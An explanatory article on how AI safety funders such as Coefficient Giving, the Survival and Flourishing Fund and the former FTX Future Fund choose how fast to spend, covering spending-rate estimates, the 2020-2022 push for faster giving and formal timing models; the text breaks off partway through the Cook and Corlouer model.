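# How AI safety funders decide how fast to spend, and whether formal timing models guide them

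## The funders and what a spending rate is

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Philanthropists pay for much of this work, and most of their money comes from a few funders. The largest of these hold far more than they give in any one year, so they have to decide how fast to spend as well as which projects to support. A funder's *spending rate* is the share of its available capital that it gives away in a year.

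Researchers have built *timing models* to help with this choice. These are equations or simulations that compute how much to spend each year to do the most good. It is not clear that such models have ever changed a real budget, because funders also rely on rules of thumb, their founders' wishes and how many good grants their staff can find.

### Who holds the money and who decides

The fortune that matters most to the field belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook in 2004 and later the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. In 2011 they started a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates projects and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of those grants. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and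 the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tuna also chairs it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with her by Stanford PACS, the university's philanthropy center.

In *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, Coacci (2025) put the couple's wealth at about $20 billion, half of it personal and half in the foundation. AI safety competes for that money with global health, farm animal welfare and about ten other causes. A *longtermist funder* gives mainly to improve the long-run future, above all by lowering the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Coefficient Giving is only partly a longtermist funder. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) estimated that longtermist work had received about 30 percent of the money Open Philanthropy allocated through the end of 2022.

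Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. Part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) judge the applications. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund. SFF had estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14–28 million, but the recommendations came to $63 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. An announced budget is therefore not always a good guide to what a funder will do.

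Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. It doesn't seek donations, and it also makes for-profit investments in the areas that interest it. The OpenAI Foundation funds work to reduce AI risks, and its capital rises and falls with the AI industry because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The FTX Future Fund drew on money that Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues made at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It started in early 2022 and ended when FTX collapsed that November.

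Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mostly pass on other people's money. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for rich donors and recommends grants to them. The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and typically gave $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. The idea of a spending rate barely applies to either organization, because their donors have already decided how much to release.

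Manifund gives these figures as of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
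| LTFF / Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | 1 |

Several of these numbers are the compiler's own estimates. The figure of 75 staff at Coefficient Giving combines 43 people on AI-focused teams with a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. Longview's 18 is about half its workforce. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from the $130 million or more in AI grants that the foundation said in June it was finalizing. By November it had still not published a list of those grants. Other figures come from the funders but have caveats. Longview has taken down the hiring page that gave the $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare and its other causes. SFF's $64 million leaves out three smaller rounds.

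Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure combines two public grant lists, $324 million for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own count as $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The two 2025 totals cover slightly different things, but either one makes Coefficient Giving by far the largest funder. It accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 2025 giving in the table and a little over 60 percent of the giving expected in 2026, so most of the money in AI safety philanthropy comes from one couple. These shares ignore some double counting where one funder's grant becomes another's budget.

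### Spending rate and funding bar

Both the numerator and the denominator of a spending rate can be hard to determine. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That leaves about $800 million from Moskovitz and Tuna, or about 4 percent of $20 billion.

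The $20 billion is the less certain number. Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and in early 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name. Coacci valued the stake at $500 million. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the stake was worth billions, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Counting the stake as available capital lowers the spending rate without any change in giving. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, a fall in AI shares would make them poorer and, if their giving stayed the same, raise their spending rates.

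The *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Lowering the bar increases spending because more projects qualify. If the funder sets its budget first, the bar is the value per dollar of the last grant that fits. This assumes *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further dollar spent in the same period achieves less than the one before. In theory, as Karnofsky explains, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every grant it might ever make, now or later, and set today's bar at the value of the worst grant it would otherwise end up funding. That bar would then determine the spending rate, but in practice nobody knows what grants will be available in 2040.

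An early minimum standard for grants came from global health. In late 2015 Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later*, a joint statement with GiveWell, adopted direct cash transfers to the world's poorest people as the benchmark. Donors could give away very large sums this way at any point in the next couple of decades, so a grant that did less good than cash was not worth making at any time. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of income, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. The average American earned about 100 times what a cash recipient consumed in a year, so a grant that benefits Americans had to return more than $100 for each dollar spent. The statement warns against taking such numbers too literally, and exempts the first exploratory grants in a new field. This kind of benchmark is much harder to apply to AI safety, where the benefit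 is a small change in the chance of a catastrophe.

### Why the pace is a real choice

Money that a funder keeps earns a return. At 5 percent a year above inflation, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years, so waiting a decade is worthwhile if a dollar spent then does more than about 61 percent as much good as a dollar spent now. A funder can also learn while it waits. Good Ventures said it started slowly because the project was young, its staff were short of time, and it expected to get better at finding and judging grants.

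But some chances to help disappear while funders wait. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the organization first identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 and then held back, partly to wait for more data. Lead does irreversible harm to children, and Tuna regrets the lost years. The worry is sharper in AI safety, because transformative AI might arrive before the saved money is spent, and grants made afterward could be too late to matter. Spending early can also bring a return, because organizations need time to hire and plan, and early money can build a field that uses later money well. Coefficient Giving's example is MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work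 full-time in AI safety and security. The funder picked this success in hindsight, so it doesn't show the average return on early grants, but it does show that a small grant can compound much faster than 5 percent a year.

So the comparison is between the return on investments and the rate at which good opportunities fade or compound. Nobody can look up the second rate, and reasonable guesses about it lead to very different budgets.

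### The arithmetic of spending down

To *spend down* is to give away all of a fortune by a set date instead of keeping a permanent endowment. Suppose a funder starts with capital K, earns a real return r each year, and pays out the same inflation-adjusted amount S at the end of each year for T years. The money lasts exactly T years if the starting capital equals the present value of all the payments:

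K = S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)^T = S × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r

Dividing through gives the annual payment as a share s of the *starting* capital, the standard annuity formula:

s = S/K = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

With r at 5 percent and T at 20 years, (1.05)^(−20) is 0.377, and s is 0.05/0.623, or 8.0 percent. With T at 50 years, s is 0.05/0.913, or 5.5 percent. As T grows without limit, s approaches 5 percent, so a funder that spends slightly less than that never runs out. These rates match the figures Karnofsky used for Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. On a $20 billion fortune, the 20-year plan pays out about $1.6 billion a year, the 50-year plan $1.1 billion, and the perpetual plan just under $1 billion.

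Karnofsky calls the difference between spending down over 20 and 50 years "not huge" in yearly terms. Choosing 20 years raises yearly spending by nearly half, which is large for grantees but modest next to the uncertainty about the real return, r. If r is 3 percent, the 20-year rate falls to 6.7 percent. If r is 8 percent, the 20-year rate is 10.2 percent, and a funder that pays out 8 percent a year never runs out. A founder's shares can easily return more or less than 5 percent a year for a decade. Forbes estimated Moskovitz's fortune at $8.1 billion around the time of Good Ventures' *Giving away a Facebook fortune*, a 2014 press profile. By late 2025 he and his wife had given away more than $4 billion and still had about $20 billion.

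The 8 percent is a share of the starting capital. A funder that instead gives 8 percent of its remaining capital each year, while earning 5 percent, shrinks its capital by 3 percent a year and still has over half of it after 20 years. To spend everything in 20 years, the funder has to keep its annual spending level as its capital shrinks. That spending is about 13 percent of the remaining capital by the eleventh year, and the share keeps rising until the end.

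### The founders' lifetime goal

Moskovitz and Tuna set a deadline for their giving before anyone built them a timing model. In their 2010 Giving Pledge letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, they promised to give "with both urgency and mindfulness" but named no date, and the pledge itself asks only for half of a fortune, in life or by will. By 2015, Good Ventures had stated that they meant to give away the vast majority of their wealth during their lifetimes and leave no endowment. In *Our Story*, the foundation's current founders' letter, they still promise to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door."

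The same 2015 statement set a budget of 5 percent of available capital for the early years, with giving to peak later, once the staff had reached full capacity. The two reasons given for the 5 percent figure did not come from a timing model. US law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5 percent a year, and 5 percent was roughly the real return the couple could expect, so giving at that rate would keep their fortune about level. The 5 percent cap did not limit giving that year, because total recommendations stayed below it. GiveWell based its recommendation of $44.4 million for its top charities on how much of the funding gap Good Ventures ought to leave to other donors.

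Tuna was 40 and Moskovitz 41 in late 2025, so a goal of giving everything away in their lifetimes allows a horizon of about 50 years at most. The lowest constant rate that would meet it is about 5.5 percent of today's capital a year. They gave 4 percent in 2025, although Tuna has since told Stanford PACS that the couple are approaching a spend-down rate. Delay would raise the required rate only modestly. If they gave 4 percent of today's capital a year for ten more years and then spent everything over the following forty, the later payments would have to be 6.6 percent of today's capital instead of 5.5. A promise to give everything away in a lifetime rules out a permanent endowment, but it allows spending $800 million next year or several times as much.

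## Measuring the rate, and the turn to faster spending from 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, several people close to the large funders came to think that the money was going out too slowly. Part of their case was the spending rate that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, estimated in its July 2021 article *Is effective altruism growing?* Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The main AI safety donors of the period belonged to it or gave alongside it. Todd's totals cover the whole movement, so they include global health and other causes as well as AI.

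### Adding up the money

Todd estimated the movement's total capital donor by donor. He counted $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna, which is 90 percent of Forbes's estimate of Moskovitz's net worth, and $16.5 billion from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. GiveWell's other donors have no shared fund, so Todd converted their gifts of about $100 million a year into a lump sum of $3.3 billion. That figure looks a little high, because at the 4 percent discount rate he gives, $100 million a year forever is worth only $2.5 billion. Smaller donors and pledges made up the remaining $3.8 billion, for a total of $46.1 billion.

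For yearly giving, Todd reused his early-2020 estimate of $420 million, about 60 percent of which went through Open Philanthropy. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019 because it sometimes makes a three- or five-year commitment and books all of it in the first year. Dividing $420 million by $46.1 billion gives 0.9 percent, though Todd calls it "just over 1%."

Todd guessed that in 2015 the same kinds of donors had about $10 billion and gave away $160 million. He estimated that their capital had since grown 37 percent a year and their giving only 21 percent, so the spending rate had fallen from 1.6 percent to 0.9 percent even though grants had more than doubled. The 37 percent figure is based on five years of growth. Over the six years from mid-2015 to July 2021, it would be 29 percent.

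### Counting FTX shares as committed money

The $16.5 billion is the weakest entry. It depends on a private funding round in July 2021 that valued FTX at $18 billion and, by Forbes' estimate, added $7.9 billion to Bankman-Fried's fortune. The founders could not have spent anywhere near $16.5 billion, because they owned most of the company and selling a large part of their stake would probably have crashed the price. They also had not yet set up a foundation.

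Todd knew this and warned that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value. He guessed that its shares were about five times as volatile as Facebook's. But he still counted Bankman-Fried's fortune at close to its full estimated value, while counting pledges made through Founders Pledge at a quarter of face value. The main error was to treat the market value of volatile shares and tokens as money already committed to charity.

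Excluding the FTX fortune leaves $29.6 billion in capital. The FTX founders were giving only millions a year, so annual giving stays close to $420 million and the spending rate rises to 1.4 percent, which is still low. The trend also changes. Over the same five years, capital without FTX grew about 24 percent a year, close to the 21 percent growth in giving, so the spending rate fell only slightly.

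The apparent shortfall in giving also halves when the estimated value of that single company's shares is left out. At the 2020 EA Leaders Forum, the median estimate was that donors should aim to give 3 percent of their capital a year. On $46.1 billion, which includes the shares, that comes to nearly $1.4 billion, about $960 million more than donors were giving. On $29.6 billion, which excludes them, it comes to about $890 million, or $470 million more.

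Todd's figure for giving was also out of date. Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy alone recommended over $400 million in 2021. If everyone else gave what Todd had estimated for early 2020, the rate for 2021 was about 1.2 percent with the FTX fortune and 1.9 percent without it.

In an October 2021 talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that his capital figures could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Errors of up to that size in the total would put the spending rate anywhere from 0.2 to 4.6 percent. That range includes the forum's 3 percent, so if his figures were that uncertain, Todd could not rule out that donors were already giving enough.

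### The rate for AI risk alone

Open Philanthropy funded many causes, so estimating its spending rate on AI safety also requires assuming how much of its money was meant for that work. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated rates for Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, as background to their own timing model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work.) They assumed that Open Philanthropy had committed at least one-sixth of its $17.8 billion to AI risk. It spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and they put the rate at no more than 2.6 percent, although their inputs give 2.7 percent. For the FTX Future Fund, they assumed a commitment of at least one-tenth of $16.6 billion and used $31 million in grants to estimate a rate of at most 1.9 percent.

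It's easy to see how much the assumed share matters. Suppose a funder has capital K and gives away G in a year. A fraction *a* of the grants goes to AI, and the funder has earmarked a fraction *b* of its capital for AI. Then

AI spending rate = aG / bK = (a / b) × (G / K)

If the funder divides its capital among causes in the same proportions as its grants, *a* equals *b* and the AI rate is the funder's overall rate. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave AI about a fifth of its grants ($80 million out of roughly $400 million), and its overall rate on $17.8 billion was 2.2 percent. If *b* is one-sixth instead, the AI rate is 2.7 percent. But Cook and Corlouer also report that AI had received about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending so far ($157 million out of roughly $1.5 billion), and using one-tenth for *b* gives an AI rate of 4.5 percent.

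The rate depends just as much on the price of the funder's shares. By October 2022 Forbes put Moskovitz's fortune at $8.2 billion. The problem with the Future Fund's rate is timing. Cook and Corlouer treat its $31 million as at least a full year's grants, but the fund had launched publicly only eight months before. The table shows how the rates change with these inputs.

| Funder and assumption | AI capital | AI grants in a year | Rate |
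|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, one-sixth of $17.8 billion | $2.97 billion | $80 million | 2.7% |
| Open Philanthropy, one-tenth of $17.8 billion | $1.78 billion | $80 million | 4.5% |
| Open Philanthropy, one-sixth of $8.2 billion | $1.37 billion | $80 million | 5.9% |
| Future Fund, one-tenth of $16.6 billion | $1.66 billion | $31 million | 1.9% |
| Future Fund, grants scaled up from eight months | $1.66 billion | $46 million | 2.8% |

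Cook and Corlouer present 2.6 and 1.9 percent as upper limits, but the figures are limits only if the AI shares were at least as large as assumed and the fortunes kept their value. Someone could also have used the same $80 million to argue that Open Philanthropy was already spending quickly on AI.

### From saving to spending

Open Philanthropy's giving grew from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to $200–300 million by 2017. It then held the amount steady for several years to evaluate its progress and build up its staff. In early 2020 Todd believed that longtermist donors were giving around 3 percent of their capital a year, and he wasn't sure whether that was too much or too little.

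Todd, who cited no timing model, described his 2021 estimate as a small update in favor of giving now. He called the argument "fairly weak by itself," because the quality of the available projects and the funders' ability to judge them also matter. He compared his 1 percent with the median answer from the forum and noted that even people drawn to patient philanthropy favored giving more than 1 percent. *Patient philanthropy* is the view that a donor who values the future as much as the present should invest most money now and give more later.

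Todd was more worried that money had grown faster than the number of people who could use it. In his example, which used partly invented numbers, donors in 2015 had $10 billion and wanted to employ 30 percent of 2,500 committed people at $100,000 each. That would cost $75 million a year, while the capital could pay out $200 million annually forever at a cautious 2 percent. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the cost rises to $225 million and the payout to $1 billion, so the yearly surplus grows from $125 million to $775 million. He called this surplus a funding overhang. By October he regretted the phrase because it made grants sound easy to get.

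In the October talk, Todd said donors could spend the extra money quickly on something that can absorb billions, such as cash transfers or clean-energy research, or they could keep a high funding bar and try to find or create better projects. He thought they were doing the second, but many EA projects would struggle to spend more than $10 million a year well. Moskovitz and Tuna's lifetime goal meant that yearly giving had to rise from about $400 million to over $1 billion, so Todd called for "megaprojects" that could each use $100 million a year. He said he didn't know what these should be, but he relayed three ideas, none of them AI safety projects: a global program to detect new pathogens, a school or university, and taking over nuclear security funding from the MacArthur Foundation, which had just left the field.

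Open Philanthropy also planned to grow quickly. Karnofsky and Berger, then its co-chief executives, aimed to roughly double its 2021 recommendations in 2022 and triple them by 2025, which implies about $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion by 2025. They planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and over 100 in four years. Much of the recent growth was in global health, where support for GiveWell's recommendations had risen from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021. Karnofsky and Berger cited no timing model for their targets.

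The FTX Future Fund started faster. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), published on February 28, said the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion, depending on how many excellent projects it found. The fund particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving at that scale. It ran a three-week open call for applications and a program of "regrantors," outsiders who could recommend grants from budgets the fund assigned them. A target that spans a factor of ten can't have come from an exact calculation of the best rate, and the announcement mentions no timing model.

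By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI. It had passed its spending minimum for the year in under four months, but less than half of the money went through its new methods, regranting ($31 million) and an open call ($27 million). The other $73 million went to 25 projects that the staff had found and chosen themselves, as foundations usually do.

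### MacAskill on omission and commission

The fullest argument for faster spending came in May 2022 from the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and one of the four people on the Future Fund's team. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, he wrote that funders could fail by commission, supporting harmful or wasteful projects and damaging the movement's culture, or by omission, doing too little with the money. He thought omission was probably more likely, partly because people criticize a charity that makes mistakes but hardly ever criticize someone for not founding an organization that should have existed.

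MacAskill described himself as unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy, but still wanted a large increase in giving. One reason was diminishing returns, which favor spreading money over many years instead of saving it all for later. He also thought recruiting people to the movement was an excellent investment. By his count, about $200 million of spending had so far generated more than $30 billion in potential donations, a return of 150 to 1. Building the capacity to give would also keep options open, since developing the ability to spend $1 billion well may take years, and a funder that has it can still choose not to spend. Holding so much money amid so much suffering also felt wrong to him, though he didn't count this as an argument about impact.

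The 150 to 1 ratio depends heavily on FTX. Bankman-Fried's fortune supported the case for spending both as money waiting to be spent and as evidence that recruiting donors pays. MacAskill thought the ratio should be much higher than 10 to 1 even for someone who thought another FTX was unlikely, but he didn't show the calculation.

He discussed *AI timelines*, a person's probabilities for when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, only briefly. He thought a decisive moment for humanity was not much more likely in the next decade than in 2072–2082. He wrote that anyone who expected transformative AI within their lifetime should spend faster than an otherwise patient donor, but he didn't say how much faster.

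In a footnote there, MacAskill also reported two results from a simple formal model by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, a donor living at a moderately influential time should give away 2.4 percent of their resources a year, or 0.83 percent if the influence of the present stays level for about fifty years and then drops permanently to a tenth of that level. He told readers not to rely on either number.

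Neither model result supports an increase as large as MacAskill had in mind. For the sake of argument, he supposed that donors would spend only their investment returns, about $2 billion a year at 5 percent, which implies capital of $40 billion. He also supposed that the Future Fund would give $300 million in 2022 and that this might be 30 percent of all EA giving, which implies a total of $1 billion. That is already 2.5 percent of capital, slightly more than the higher model result. The lower result is below even the 0.9 percent in Todd's estimate. The model could justify the growth in giving since 2020, but MacAskill needed his other reasons to justify a further increase to 5 percent.

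One of these was that experiments cost little compared with the sums donors would eventually have to spend. He imagined 100 grants of $100,000, of which 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20 percent more good per dollar than the worst grant the funder would otherwise make. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. This is a fair argument for experiments, but it assumes that about one small grant in a hundred uncovers a $100 million project, and he was trying to solve a shortage of such projects.

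He also pointed to the Gates Foundation, which is good at giving at scale but was giving far less than it needed to meet its own deadline. It gave about $6 billion a year, while its assets, including Warren Buffett's pledge, had reached $316 billion. To spend that down over 50 years at a 5 percent return, it would have to give more than $17 billion a year.

In an appendix, MacAskill listed what he saw as the strongest reasons against a dramatic increase in spending. Bad spending might do lasting damage to the movement's culture. Donors might later need enormous sums at short notice, for instance to buy computing power in the run-up to AGI or to respond to a terrible pandemic. And returns might diminish so quickly that scaling up would be a distraction. The second reason bears on AI timelines, because a donor who expects AGI soon has reason both to spend now and to keep money for the final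 years before it arrives, a trade-off MacAskill left open.

### The objections of 2022

By the time MacAskill wrote, people were already debating fast spending on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. In April, a pseudonymous writer called CitizenTen warned in *The vultures are circling* that easy money was attracting people who cared more about their careers than about doing good. In a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, CitizenTen reported hearing of Discord servers where people discussed how to game grant applications, and pointed to a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions attached. CitizenTen conceded that this had "yet to become an actual problem," and a commenter asked for evidence.

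In *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics*, Kuhn (2022) warned that a few opportunists could do serious damage. If dishonest applicants merely took half the money, the movement would lose half its effectiveness, which Kuhn thought tolerable when the best projects do many times more good than the average one. But Kuhn argued that people who want only money and power are better at getting them. They prefer to work with each other and have reason to distort the information that reaches funders. Honest people find the atmosphere unpleasant and leave. Unless someone intervened, Kuhn expected the share of "grift" to end up closer to 100 percent.

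Kuhn based this on large companies, where he thought self-interested managers push out the others. He had little evidence from EA itself. Several people had told him about others who said they could get free things by saying a few of the right words, and one grantee had admitted that their case was weak by the donor's own standards. He still thought more funding was probably great on net. Commenters replied that funding bars remained high, that many sincere applicants got nothing, and that a group might get early money with the right words but would need results to get more. When someone asked for an example of an AI safety organization that had lost funding because of poor results, commenters named two.

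A second group of critics worried about reputation and judgment. Flights, retreats and free dinners for students could look self-serving and put off the people the movement most wanted. Generous grants could also tempt applicants to adopt their funders' beliefs. MacAskill called a bad reputation one of the leading threats to the movement's existence, but he thought most of the embarrassing cases were avoidable. He advised people to stop joking about money and to avoid luxury, especially on campuses. To protect independent thinking, he recommended a wider range of funders and gave the Future Fund's regrantors as an example. Regrantors spread out the decisions, but their money still came from the same few donors.

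One complaint was that a small team could not vet so many grants so quickly. Beckstead (2022), the fund's chief executive, replied in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that two people had reviewed every application to the open call, and that two or more further experts had reviewed most of those the fund went on to support. The staff also checked regrantors' proposals for possible harms, effects on the community and conflicts of interest. Beckstead conceded that some grantees might be spending more than they should and that the fund had explained itself poorly. The fund gave no feedback on the vast majority of about 1,700 applications because he thought it would take too much time away from making grants. Several commenters replied that giving a short list of standard reasons for rejection would take little time.

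Beckstead was defending the vetting of grantees. One commenter raised a risk from the funder, asking whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could hurt the whole movement. Nobody from the fund replied, and FTX collapsed six months later.

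## Building a model of when to spend

The people who called for faster giving in 2021 and 2022 mostly started from a measured spending rate that looked low to them. A timing model instead starts from assumptions about investment returns, risks and diminishing returns, and calculates a spending rate from them. Philip Trammell, the economist whose two figures MacAskill put in a footnote, worked on the simplest kind of model at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Michael Dickens, who writes about giving on the EA Forum, built models around AI timelines, as Cook and Corlouer did later. Open Philanthropy made a separate simulation for its global health budget.

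### The simplest rule

Suppose a funder has capital K that earns a real return r, and spends c dollars a year. The value of the last dollar spent in a year is proportional to c^(−n), so returns diminish faster when n is higher. Doubling a year's spending halves the value of the last dollar if n is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if n is 2. The *discount rate*, d, is the yearly rate at which the funder lowers the value of later results, for example because a catastrophe may come first.

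Under the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another can't do any more good. A dollar kept until year t becomes e^(rt) dollars, and each of them is then worth e^(−dt) × c(t)^(−n). The product has to be the same in every year:

e^((r − d)t) × c(t)^(−n) = constant

It follows that spending grows at (r − d)/n a year. The present value of all this spending must equal the starting capital:

K = ∫ c(0) × e^((r − d)t/n) × e^(−rt) dt = c(0) / (r − (r − d)/n)

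The share of capital to spend is therefore

s = c(0)/K = r − (r − d)/n

Capital grows at r − s, which equals (r − d)/n, so the share stays the same every year. If the formula gives zero or less, there is no best rate, because waiting another year is always better than spending.

Dickens gives an equivalent formula in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020). He credits the result to the economist Frank Ramsey, who derived it in 1928, and this form of it to Trammell. The formula also agrees with *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021), which calls a movement "patient" if d is less than r − gn, where g is the growth rate of labor productivity. Rearranged, this condition means that spending under the best plan grows faster than g.

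When n is 1, the share equals the discount rate, whatever the return. A higher return makes saved money grow faster, but it also increases spending in later years, so the last dollar spent then does less good. These two effects cancel when n is 1. Trammell suggested spending at the discount rate as a rule of thumb for ordinary times in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview on patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

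The answer then depends entirely on d. Trammell looked briefly at foundations and religious orders that were meant to last, and found that they typically kept to their purpose for about 200 years. From this he tentatively put the risk of losing the money, or of later trustees changing its purpose, at 0.5 percent a year. A donor who counts no other risk should give away 0.5 percent of capital a year, or $5 million from a $1 billion fund. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) similarly concludes that patient donors should usually invest most of their money.

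The 0.5 percent figure applies to institutions built to outlast their founders, and Moskovitz and Tuna do not want such an institution. Individuals change their minds much faster. Dickens guessed from surveys of effective altruists that roughly 10 percent a year drift away from their commitments, though perhaps fewer among the wealthy. Under the rule, a donor who faced that risk and could not bind their future self would spend 10 percent a year.

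AI timelines also enter the model through the discount rate. Suppose AGI would end all useful spending, either because everyone dies or because nobody needs charity afterward, and suppose its chance of arriving is the same every year. If the median arrival is ten years away, the yearly rate is ln(2)/10, or 6.9 percent. Adding Trammell's 0.5 percent gives a discount rate, and so a spending rate, of 7.4 percent. The table shows the rule's results for other medians and values of n, assuming a 5 percent return.

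| Median time to AGI | n = 0.7 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI ignored | always wait | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 30 years | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 years | 8.5% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 5 years | 18.4% | 14.4% | 9.7% |

In most of these cases, timelines affect the spending rate far more than n does. A funder whose median timeline shortens from 30 years to 5 should spend at least twice as fast, and almost ten times as fast if returns to spending diminish slowly. Sharply diminishing returns bring every recommended spending rate closer to the 5 percent investment return, because they make uneven spending wasteful.

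The assumption that AGI ends useful spending is a strong one. Dickens pointed out that AGI might leave the world in a middle state where money can still do good, and he put the discount rate for AI at between 0.1 and 2.97 percent a year. The top figure is based on a 2020 forecast from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median date for AGI was 2043. He also converted a 2013 survey with a median of 2050 into 1.11 percent a year, but a median 37 years away implies 1.9 percent.

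The rule also assumes a single funder. If several donors support the same work, one donor's saving may lead another to spend more, and Trammell thought this was likely for small donors alongside Open Philanthropy. In his 2020 paper, a patient donor with impatient partners often does best to invest everything until it is rich enough to subsidize their future spending. Open Philanthropy was large enough in AI safety for the single-funder assumption to be roughly right, but the table may be wrong for a small donor.

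Trammell also roughly estimated that the movement was spending 5 percent of its assets a year. Under the rule, that would be right if the discount rate were 5 percent, which he thought was a little high. He saw about a one-in-three chance that he would later wish he had recommended less saving.

### Dickens's model of an uncertain date

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens replaced the constant yearly chance of AGI with an uncertain arrival date, and also treated the research spending needed to make AGI safe as uncertain. Both follow log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, so AGI may take several times longer than the median.

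Once a decade, the funder decides how much of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If its total research has reached the amount needed when AGI arrives, it receives a payoff equal to the logarithm of its remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies and the payoff is zero. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest expected payoff over two centuries.

If the median date for AGI is about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is only ten years away, the funder should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade, then 1–2 percent if AGI still hasn't come.

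Dickens called this a toy model and used it mainly to test the intuition that shorter timelines justify faster spending. The model supports that intuition, but the specific spending levels it produces are less reliable. The funder chooses how much to spend only once a decade, which keeps the calculation manageable but is a long interval for someone who thinks AGI may be ten years away. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale.

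### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer published a more detailed model on October 24, 2022, a few weeks before FTX collapsed. They treated all the money earmarked for AI risk as one fund and looked for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well. The fund can buy research and influence. Research means the knowledge, people and safe systems needed to make AGI go well, assuming the funder's side controls it. Influence means control over how AGI is developed, through personal connections or policy.

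Three equations describe how the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time. Spending on research is x, and spending on influence is y:

dM/dt = r(t) × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^a × R^b − k × R

dI/dt = c(t) × y^A × I^B − m × I

The exponents a and A set how quickly returns diminish, and b and B set whether each stock gets cheaper or more expensive to build as it grows. Research loses value at rate k as AI methods change, and influence fades at rate m as new AI developers appear. The factor c(t) falls over time because more people compete to influence the same developers.

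Research and influence combine into preparedness, P:

P = (g × R^q + (1 − g) × I^q)^(1/q)

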